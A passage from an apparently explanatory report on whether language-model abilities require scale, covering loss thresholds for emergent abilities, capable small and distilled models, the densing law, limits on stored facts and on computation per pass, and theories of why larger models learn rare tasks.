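Du and colleagues proposed plotting abilities against pretraining loss, which reflects both parameters and data. They trained models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and a model of 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. All three models had the same architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 sets of questions, and plotted each copy's scores against its loss.

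On each test, the three models' points fell on the same curve of score against loss. They should have followed separate curves if size had an effect beyond its effect on loss. On a set of trivia questions, the correlation between score and loss was −0.994 across all the copies.

On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU's exam questions, their Chinese equivalent, and a set of school maths problems in English and in Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. The threshold was nearly the same for both languages and for both multiple-choice and written answers. Du and colleagues suggest that these four tests are harder. A reading test in the same format as MMLU showed no threshold, but it gave the model a passage to find the answer in.

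A saved copy from the middle of a run has not finished its learning-rate schedule, so Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Plotted against loss, these models' scores also mostly fell on common curves, and all of them stayed near chance on the four hard tests. Published results for Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, fitted the same pattern, except that the largest model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss.

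Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher pretraining loss lack and models with lower loss have. If η is the threshold, putting DeepMind's formula into the condition L < η gives the number of parameters a model needs:

N > (A / (η − L₀ − B/D^β))^(1/α)

This explains why a series of models trained on the same number of tokens can show a threshold in size. Training on more tokens makes B/D^β smaller, so the required N falls. But even with unlimited data, N has to be larger than (A / (η − L₀))^(1/α), so a loss threshold still implies a minimum number of parameters. We cannot yet say precisely what that minimum is. With DeepMind's original constants and a threshold of 2.00, it is about 1.5 billion parameters, but if L₀ were 1.79 instead of 1.69, it would be about 4.6 billion.

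The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on Du's text with Du's tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500, but the first model's tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens and the second's into 200. Their losses per token are then 2.0 and 2.5. To compare models from different developers, Du and colleagues suggest testing them on the same public text and correcting for the size of their vocabularies.

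Using loss also changes the question, because loss results from the number of parameters and the data that developers choose. Loss is also measured on any mathematics and exam questions in the text, so a link between low loss and high scores is expected and is weak evidence of what produced either.

### Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

Because loss is an average over all kinds of text, it can hide differences that matter for a particular task. Suppose a test text is 90% web pages and 10% mathematics. One model has a loss of 2.0 on both parts, and another has 2.05 on the web pages and 1.55 on the mathematics. Both average 2.0, but the second is much better at predicting mathematics. Models trained on different data mixtures could easily differ in this way.

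*LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that training data largely determines how a model's loss on its training text relates to its loss on other tasks, and that architecture has little effect. The experiments compared Llama models, which are transformers, with Mamba models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. After training on about 8 billion tokens of the same data, the two closely matched in loss on the test tasks at both model sizes compared. This extends Du's result beyond transformers, but the runs were short, and comparing losses might not reveal a threshold in accuracy. Another architecture might also fit the training data equally well but generalize differently to new tasks.

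*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better than smaller ones with equal loss, even when trained on the same data. The paper tested each model by training a simple classifier on its internal values. The larger models' advantage was 6.9% on text generated from a formal grammar, 4.5% on text from a simpler statistical model, and 2.0% on text written by a language model. The training algorithm also made a difference, as did continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling. Du and colleagues reply that the theory behind these results applies only to models close to the lowest loss they can reach, and that most large language models stop training well before that.

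*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) is harder to answer with that reply. It compares five groups of models. Within each group, the models had the same design, size and number of training tokens, and differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Lower loss usually went with better results on later tasks. But in three groups, some models with similar losses had different results, and in three, some models did worse than others with higher loss. Several of these groups had trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's ratio and far less than Llama 3 8B received. Parameters, tokens and compute could not have predicted the differences either, because they were identical within each group.

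Loss remains a good guide to average performance. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) used low-compute training runs to predict both the loss of larger models and their average error over many tasks, including models trained on far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind recommended.

### Which measure suits which question

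The best measure depends on why someone wants to know whether an ability needs scale.

| Question | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Could a model that runs on a laptop have the ability? | Parameters |
| Who could afford to train a model that has it? | Training compute |
| Has a model seen enough relevant text? | Tokens of that kind of text, with repeats counted separately |
| When during a training run will the ability appear? | Pretraining loss, with the same text and tokenizer |

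Compute is only a rough guide to cost. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) points out that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract count of the work a model requires, while the actual cost also depends on how efficiently hardware and software do that work. Training compute also excludes the compute used for inference.

A result can refute a claim about parameters but still fit the matching claim about loss. Among Du's 28 smaller models, every model with up to 6 billion parameters was near chance on MMLU, but none had seen more than 500 billion tokens. The 6-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens did better than chance once its loss was low enough. This refutes the claim that MMLU requires more than 6 billion parameters, which the 28 models alone might have suggested. It fits the claim that, with this text and tokenizer, a model needs a loss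 below about 2.2.

Comparisons between models from different developers are harder to interpret. The original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on MMLU with fewer parameters and less compute, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training tokens and better-filtered text. So neither GPT-3's parameter count nor its compute was necessary for its MMLU score. The result does not test a loss threshold, because the two models were trained on different text and their published losses are not on the same scale. A model trained on Du's data mixture would refute Du's threshold if it scored clearly above chance with a loss well above 2.2, or still scored at chance with a loss well below 2.2.

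## Testing whether scale is necessary: capable small models and capacity limits

A single small model can refute the claim that an ability needs more parameters if it meets two conditions. It must have the same ability as the large models, not an easier version of it. It must also not rely on scale in another form, such as far more training text, much more computation per answer, or training text written by a much larger model.

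Failures by small models are weaker evidence. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) shows that small models can fail to learn tasks they are able to represent. Poor tuning may also cause failures. When Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings, 28.1% of them came close to the best achievable loss at 134 million parameters, but only 7.9% did at 4 million.

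### Small models trained on simple text

Models of about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English was too hard for such small models or web text covered too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words a three- or four-year-old would know. To keep the stories varied, they asked for each one to include three random words from a list of about 1,500. Eldan and Li then trained small transformers on the stories and had them continue about 50 story openings, ten times each. GPT-4 graded the results out of ten.

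| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model | 1 million | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| TinyStories model | 8 million | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | not published | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

The 8-million-parameter model beat one more than 90 times its size, so coherent English doesn't inherently need hundreds of millions of parameters. But the comparison favors the small model, which can write only children's stories, while GPT-2 was trained on general web text. GPT-4 also helped write the training stories and may rate prose like its own more highly.

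Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, simplified the language of the training data without using a large model. They filtered ordinary web text and books, keeping only passages made up almost entirely of words from a vocabulary of about 21,000, drawn from transcripts of speech to children. They trained a model with 165 million parameters on 22 billion tokens of this text. They then gave it eight standard language tests with no worked examples, after removing every question that used words outside the vocabulary. Researchers had previously seen the ability to do new tasks from a prompt alone mostly in models with billions of parameters.

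The small model averaged 0.64, against 0.62 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same questions and 0.45 for guessing. It was far ahead of Pythia on two tests, picking the more plausible cause or effect of an event (0.83 to 0.68) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.79 to 0.50). It tied on two others and lost on the remaining four. On the unfiltered tests it averaged 0.56, below Pythia's 0.61. On seven of the filtered tests, its average fell from 0.62 with no solved examples in the prompt to 0.54 with four. Simpler language therefore let a model with 165 million parameters show some abilities of larger models, but not the few-shot learning that GPT-3 was known for. Muckatira and colleagues suspect that few-shot learning takes a larger model even in simplified language.

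### Small models taught by larger ones

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, or it can train on text that the teacher generated, as the TinyStories models did.

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the second method to programming. Its model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained for about eight passes over fewer than 7 billion tokens. The training text combined Python code that a filter selected as instructive with textbooks written by GPT-3.5, which also wrote the exercises used for fine-tuning. Training took roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, phi-1 solved 50.6% on the first attempt. GPT-3.5 scored 47%,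 and StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, scored 33.6%, or about 41% with a better prompt.

A version with 350 million parameters levelled off at a score of 12% when trained on unfiltered code. Filtering the code raised the score to 18%, adding the synthetic textbooks raised it to 20%, and fine-tuning on the exercises raised it to 45%.

That last jump looks suspicious because the exercises have the same format as HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues found no copied questions. They then removed every exercise that even loosely resembled a HumanEval problem, 354,000 of 880,000 under the strictest rule, and retrained the full-size model. It still scored 45.1%, against 41.5% for StarCoder. But on the 48 problems with no close relative among the exercises, the original phi-1 solved 29.2% and StarCoder 31.2%. On 50 new and deliberately odd problems, graded by GPT-4,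 phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. It seems that phi-1 matched a model twelve times its size at writing short Python functions, and that training on similar problems explains most of its extra points on HumanEval.

The follow-up, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), compares two 1.3-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The first, trained only on filtered web pages, solved less than 3% of them. The second, phi-1.5, was trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and solved 40.2% by writing short programs to compute the answers, so a model of this size can do far better than the first result suggested.

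Distillation of reasoning became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. R1 itself solved 79.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning before it answers, solved 9.3%.

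Each of these students learned from a much larger model, so scale still played a part in producing them. Because the finished student runs without its teacher, it refutes the claim that a network needs more parameters than the student has to represent the ability. It doesn't refute the claim that someone had to train a large model first, but even there the teacher is more of a convenience than a logical requirement. People could have written phi-1's synthetic textbooks, which amount to fewer than a billion tokens, or at most about 7,500 books of 100,000 words. The 582-million-parameter model that taught itself to add longer and longer numbers had no larger teacher. The difference between first developing an ability and copying it matters to anyone worried about who could build a dangerous model, because copying is cheap even though the first model may be very expensive.

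### Small open models in late 2026

The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, scores around chance on MMLU, the exam questions on which Du and colleagues found a threshold, and below 5% on GSM8K, according to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026). In November 2026, Ai2, an American research institute, released Olmicro, a successor to Pythia with five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that even the smallest model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Training that model took about 10²¹ operations, around a twentieth of the compute used for the largest Pythia, which was trained on some 300 billion tokens. The multiple-choice questions cover more than MMLU, so the two results are not perfectly comparable, but neither parameter count nor compute can explain why the newer model does so well.

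The largest Olmicro model is a stronger case. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to this 2.7-billion-parameter model raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, from 37.4% to 77.3%. That step didn't need answers from a teacher model, but earlier stages may have included text by larger models, since Ai2 added 100 billion curated tokens after the main pretraining. PyTorchKR also reports that the model scored 35% on the 2026 AIME after further training. Ai2 has published the training data, so others can search it for test questions, but it has not released the model versions that achieved these maths scores.

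Other small models do well on broad sets of tasks, which answers the objection that small models only look capable on narrow tests. In September, 智东西's *2B参数！国产“小钢炮”模型开源，打赢12B谷歌Gemma 4* (2026) reported that the Chinese model MiniCPM5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, had beaten Google's Gemma 4 12B on the combined index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. A larger model in the same family, released in December, has 15 billion parameters but activates only 2.77 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it 11 points on a newer version of the index, against 6 for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B.

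This model writes about 84,000 tokens per task. A model spends roughly two operations per active parameter on each token, so each task takes 2 × 2.77 billion × 84,000, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. GPT-3 would need less than a tenth of that to write a 100-token answer. Models like this show that an ability doesn't need many parameters, but they don't show that it needs little computation.

The table sets the main cases against the three objections.

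| Case | Did it do without a larger teacher? | Does the ability cover many kinds of task? | Could leaked test items explain the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | No | No | Unlikely: the openings were new |
| phi-1 | No | No, short Python functions | Not entirely: it also did well on new problems |
| Simplified-language model | Yes | Partly, within a small vocabulary | Possibly: the tests were public |
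| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | No | No, mainly mathematics and code | Possibly: the 2024 problems were public |
| Olmicro 2.7B | Partly: reinforcement learning needed none | Yes | Open to checking: the data are public |

None of them clears all three without some doubt. They fail on different points, however, so no single objection disposes of them all.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly small models are catching up. They define a model's capability density as

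ρ = N̂ / N

where N is the model's actual number of parameters and N̂ is the number that a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The reference models that the team trained have at most about 800 million parameters, too few to do better than guessing on most of the tests. The team therefore estimated N̂ in two steps. One curve relates size to the loss on worked answers to the test questions, and another, fitted with the help of larger open models, relates that loss to the score.

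Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density followed ln ρ = At + B, with A about 0.007 per day, so it doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. A later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released up to April 2025, and its doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months and falls about elevenfold in a year.

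The law concerns parameter counts much more than compute. The density calculation assumes that every reference model was trained on one trillion tokens, but doesn't adjust for how many the tested model was trained on. Llama 3 8B's density is higher partly because it was trained on 15 trillion. Leaked test items would also raise density. Xiao and colleagues have a stake in the result, since some of them work for the company behind the MiniCPM models. Their main example is a MiniCPM model that matched Mistral 7B four months later with 35% of the parameters. However, they also found that shrinking an existing model by pruning or distillation usually lowered its density, so compressing large models can't be the main source of the trend.

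Large models are also getting smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a 276-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the lab's earlier 975-billion-parameter model.

### How many facts fit into a model

The halving cannot continue for every ability, because some information cannot be compressed. General knowledge is not enough to work out the year a small museum opened, so a model that answers from memory must have stored it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. Newer models were hardly better than older ones of the same size. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from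 zero, whereas the densing law would predict 0.0129.

Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, so the link with size probably looks stronger than it is. The result still fits the idea that better training reduces the number of parameters needed for reasoning but not for storing facts. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did, as expected if the facts are spread across all the experts.

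Li cites two measurements of how much one parameter can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits of memorisation. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) The figures differ mainly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used made-up biographies and counted only what the model had learned about each person, although it also had to learn the wording around the facts and link each fact to a name. Morris and colleagues used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so every improvement in prediction counted as memorisation. The lower figure is the better guide to usable facts, but it assumes that the model sees each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, capacity is about half as large.

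At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. Storing a founding year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, if there are about 500 possible years. Storing one name out of a million possible names takes about 20 bits.

| Kind of fact | Bits per fact | Facts at 2 bits per parameter | Facts at 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 9 | 222 million | 400 million |
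| One name out of a million | 20 | 100 million | 180 million |

These are upper limits, because a real model also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning. If only a tenth of its parameters stored facts, the model could hold about 22 million founding years. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

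Scale is necessary for recall from memory because a model needs enough parameters to store the facts, whatever the data or training method. Retrieval relaxes this limit by using a search program to find relevant documents and put them into the prompt, so the model reads the fact instead of remembering it. Li notes earlier evidence that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts that the model fails to recall from memory.

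### How many steps fit into one pass

The number of layers sets a different limit. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it produces, so the number of successive steps per token is fixed no matter how hard the question is. In the TinyStories experiments, a model with a single layer got some factual prompts right but none of those that required keeping track of the characters and plot. At the same width, adding a second layer raised the score for following instructions from 5.8 to 8.0, but the grammar score only from 7.4 to 8.0.

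Tracking five cups through a list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 steps if the swaps are followed one at a time. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only about ten rounds, because a transformer's layers can work on many positions at once. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed. Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹, as theorists generally expect, then tracking five cups lies outside TC⁰, and for any such model some list would be too long to follow in one pass. A deeper model can handle longer lists, but it too has a limit.

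Written-out reasoning avoids this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass. A small model can write down the order of the cups after every swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. In theory, a transformer of fixed depth that can write enough intermediate steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. Tiny recursive networks, which solve puzzles, gain extra steps in a similar way by passing their results through the same few layers many times.

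Long chains of steps require high accuracy, though. A model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right, unless it corrects its mistakes. Extra reasoning also can't recover a founding year that the model never stored. The model would have to retrieve the year from an external source, and retrieval doesn't shorten long calculations.

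## Why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss

Small models can learn long addition when trained on it, but they often fail at sums when they learn only from ordinary text. Huang and colleagues propose that this happens because training text contains many tasks and a small network has room for only some of them. In their account, training favors the tasks that lower the average loss most, so a small network doesn't learn the rare ones, however long it trains.

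### Loss that more data cannot remove

In the scaling law, unlimited training text removes the data term, B/D^β, but not the size term, A/N^α. If a small model's size term is larger than a bigger model's entire excess loss (its loss above the minimum, L₀), no amount of training text can bring the small model's loss down to the bigger model's.

DeepMind's constants give a rough estimate of 0.25 for the excess loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. A 10-billion-parameter model could match that after training on roughly 14 trillion tokens, but a 1-billion-parameter model would still have an excess loss of 0.35 after unlimited text. Models with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text.

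Huang and colleagues make the argument with two exponents. They assume that excess loss falls as 1/N^0.34 when developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, and as 1/N^0.46 when data is unlimited. Both exponents equal α in DeepMind's formula, so these figures don't fit it, but the conclusion still holds. Under the formula, a model trained with the optimal division of compute has an excess loss of (1 + α/β) × A/N^α, about 2.2 times what it would have with unlimited text. A model less than about a tenth of its size can never match that loss, however much text it trains on.

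Huang and colleagues treat this step as motivation, not proof, because loss may not follow a power law all the way to unlimited data. The step also concerns average loss, which doesn't show which tasks the small model misses.

### Which features a network keeps

To find out what small models miss, the researchers built a simpler problem with up to 32 tasks. Each task depends on features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature. A feature's strength is the error that remains on its task if the network lacks it. The network compresses its input into N numbers, where N is its width, and computes the answer to every task from them.

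Leaving out a feature raises the average loss by the feature's strength multiplied by how often its task comes up. This product is the feature's utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

The total loss is the sum of the utilities of the missing features, so the network with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on (1/j² for the j-th feature), and a rare task has a single feature of strength 1. The table gives some of the utilities.

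| Feature | Strength | Utility if the rare task is 1% of the data | Utility if the rare task is 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, 1st | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Common task, 4th | 0.0625 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Common task, 5th | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Common task, 9th | 0.0123 | 0.0122 | 0.0117 |
| Common task, 10th | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| Rare task | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |

When the rare feature accounts for 1% of the data, nine common features have higher utility, so the network needs a width of 10 (the rare feature's critical width) to keep it. At 5%, only four common features have higher utility, and the critical width drops to 5.

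A network of width 9 could represent the rare feature with just one of its nine numbers. It misses the feature because using the ninth number to refine the common task lowers the average loss slightly more.

The same ranking also accounts for a task's complexity. A task that depends on many weak features takes more width to learn in full, because each feature has low utility. When Huang and colleagues varied complexity as well as frequency, some features of rare tasks ranked above the weaker features of more common tasks, and the networks learned them according to that ranking.

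In the simplest test, each of the 32 tasks had one feature, and all the features were equally strong. A network of width N learned almost exactly the N most frequent tasks. In another test, networks were trained for a million steps instead of the usual 100,000. On the tasks they had not fitted by then, they still did no better than always predicting the average answer.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

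The ranking describes the best possible network, but training has to reach that network one batch at a time, and most batches may contain no example of a rare task. While the network still has much to learn about the common tasks, the parameter updates from those tasks are large and can undo what it learned from the last rare example, an effect called interference.

Huang and colleagues prove that the combined update from the common tasks is at most a constant times the square root of the loss that training could still remove on those tasks. A wide network has room for nearly everything useful in the common tasks, so their updates become small and what it has learned about the rare task survives until that task next appears. A narrow network loses this progress and has to start from scratch each time.

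The forgetting is easy to calculate for a single neuron and two tasks, one common and one rare. Suppose the neuron serves the common task, and an example of the rare task has just turned it slightly towards that task. Each batch of the common task multiplies that turn by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, so about e^(−2ηG) of it remains after G batches. With a learning rate of 0.01, 82% remains after 10 batches and 14% after 100.

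To separate the effect of forgetting from that of rarity, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put many examples of it in one batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but they hurt narrow ones far more. The wide networks retained enough from each appearance of the task to build on what they had learned when it next appeared.

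### The test on language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models using the recipe for OLMo, Ai2's openly documented model family. The models came in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The training text included two tasks invented for the study, so the models could not have encountered them elsewhere. For each task, the researchers chose 100 random tokens and assigned each a number from 0 to 99, but never gave the models these numbers.

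In the comparison task, each example has two of these tokens and a third that marks whether the first token's number is smaller than the second's. In "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" means "true". In modular addition, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the other two, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing, so a model could not do well just by memorising the training pairs.

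The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. A batch in the comparison runs holds about 4 million tokens. At the lowest frequency, a full run of 50,000 batches therefore includes only about 5,000 examples, an average of one per training pair.

In modular addition, larger models solved pairs they had not seen in training, at example frequencies where smaller models failed. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* describes grokking, a sudden change from memorising the training pairs to applying the rule. It happened only in the larger models, and only when examples were frequent enough.

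For the comparison task, the researchers also plotted loss on the task against loss on ordinary web text. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, all the model sizes followed roughly the same curve, so size only made learning faster. With one example per batch, larger models had a lower task loss than smaller ones with the same web-text loss, and the smaller models levelled off one after another. This limits the finding of Du and colleagues that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities, which may hold only for skills that are common in the training text.

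The spacing of examples also affected language models. Task loss was higher when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in every batch, although the total number of examples was the same.

#### Features and gradients inside the models

The researchers also looked for the features a model needs for each task. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the first layer's internal values ordered the 100 tokens along a single direction. To check that the model used this direction, they copied the value along it from one example into another (patching), and the answer changed as predicted 96% of the time. For modular addition, they looked for wave-like patterns that earlier studies had found in networks that learn this task. Larger models and models that saw more examples acquired both kinds of feature faster. Models with more of these features also scored higher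 on the test pairs.

To look for interference, Huang and colleagues compared the direction in which ordinary text moved the relevant neurons with the direction that would improve the comparison task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was practically zero (0.00008, with a spread of 0.02), so ordinary text hardly disturbed the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. This positive average doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary text helped, because the value varied widely from batch to batch, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to random collisions.

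These measurements are consistent with the interference account, but they don't prove that interference is why the small models fail. A stronger test would be to remove the interference from a small language model and check whether it then learns the task.

Huang and colleagues don't claim that their account fully explains scaling. What a network can represent and how efficiently it learns from each example also matter. They did not test larger language models or models trained on far more text than is usual for their size. They gave their invented tasks frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from its ordinary text. In the language models, they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. The invented tasks also have little in common with the rest of the text, whereas many natural skills build on one another.

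### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

An earlier paper, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), also ranks what a network learns by how often it is useful. It supposes that predicting text takes many separate facts and skills, which it calls quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. In this model, the frequency of the k-th most used skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), so a few skills are needed constantly and a great many only rarely.

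If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, a network that has learned the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to the combined frequency of the remaining skills. That sum is approximately proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the excess loss is proportional to 1/N^α, as in the scaling law. With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as many parameters would reduce the excess loss to about 40% of its previous value. The network learns each skill abruptly, but the overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over thousands of skills.

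Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen with networks trained on 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular three of 100 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. As the networks got wider, they abruptly learned one subtask after another, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly.

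The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This could mean that several skills contribute to each prediction, or that learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could come from variation between seeds.

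They then grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameter changes would help the smallest Pythia model predict them better. One group contained numbers that continued a sequence. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result fits the theory, but it would also fit many others.

Later work has partly supported the theory. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study that measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with more parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training steps.

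### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask how a model could become good at combinations of skills it has never seen together. They take the scaling law as given and don't explain how training works. In their theory, understanding a passage of text requires several skills drawn at random from a large set. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly about passages that need the skill, so competence rises gradually. They also assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the model's excess loss.

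Passages combine skills at random, so when a model misunderstands only a small set of passages, few skills can have an unusually large share of their passages in that set. A model with low overall loss must therefore be reasonably competent at most skills.

The argument extends from single skills to combinations by joining passages together. Suppose a model makes serious mistakes on 10% of passages. Ten times the parameters and data roughly halve its excess loss, and its mistakes fall to 5%. If we join the passages two at a time, at most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake. If each original passage needed k random skills, each joined passage needs 2k, which can be treated as k random pairs. The calculation that applied to single skills before scaling now applies to pairs, and after another tenfold increase it applies to groups of four.

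Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a model that is good at 10,000 individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, a larger model would be good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups and only 10¹³ tokens, so the training text cannot have contained most of them.

The guarantee applies to most skills and combinations of skills, but not to any particular one, and only for text like the training text. The theory also implies that combinations of frequent skills tend to emerge sooner, which agrees with the other two accounts.

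### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | What size provides | What a small model misses | Can more text make up for size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Room for more features, and less overwriting | Features with low utility | Not below the critical width |
| Michaud and colleagues | Room for more separate skills | The least used skills | Not once the network is full |
| Arora and Goyal | Lower loss | Competence at larger combinations | Yes, as far as it lowers the loss |

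The OLMo results bear on two of these differences. In Arora and Goyal's theory, a small and a large model with the same loss get the same guarantee. But at one example per batch, the larger OLMo models did better on the comparison task at equal general loss. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows for failures on some skills, but it shows that loss alone is a poor guide to rare skills. In the quantization model, a network with spare capacity learns a skill once the training data contain enough examples of it, so the spacing of the examples should make no difference, but it did in OLMo. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they treat size purely as capacity, although larger networks also learn more efficiently. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts their model so that the benefit of extra parameters depends on how much unique text is available.

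In another theory, frequency matters much less. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies networks that store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' internal patterns overlap. When the overlap is strong, loss falls in inverse proportion to width, largely regardless of how common each feature is. Extra width then reduces interference among all the features instead of letting the network represent the next most common one. The toy network of Huang and colleagues is linear and gains nothing from overlap, so its sharp cut-off at N features may be more gradual in a real transformer. The superposition theory predicts an exponent of 1 for width, and the measured exponent in open language models is 0.91. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a match doesn't identify the mechanism, and that a better test would change the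 width or the feature statistics and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

Arora and Goyal describe skills that can recur in any combination, while Huang describes tasks that share nothing with each other. A model may therefore need little extra size to learn a rare task that combines common skills, but much more to learn one with features of its own, such as an arbitrary code.

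### Raising a task's frequency instead of the model's size

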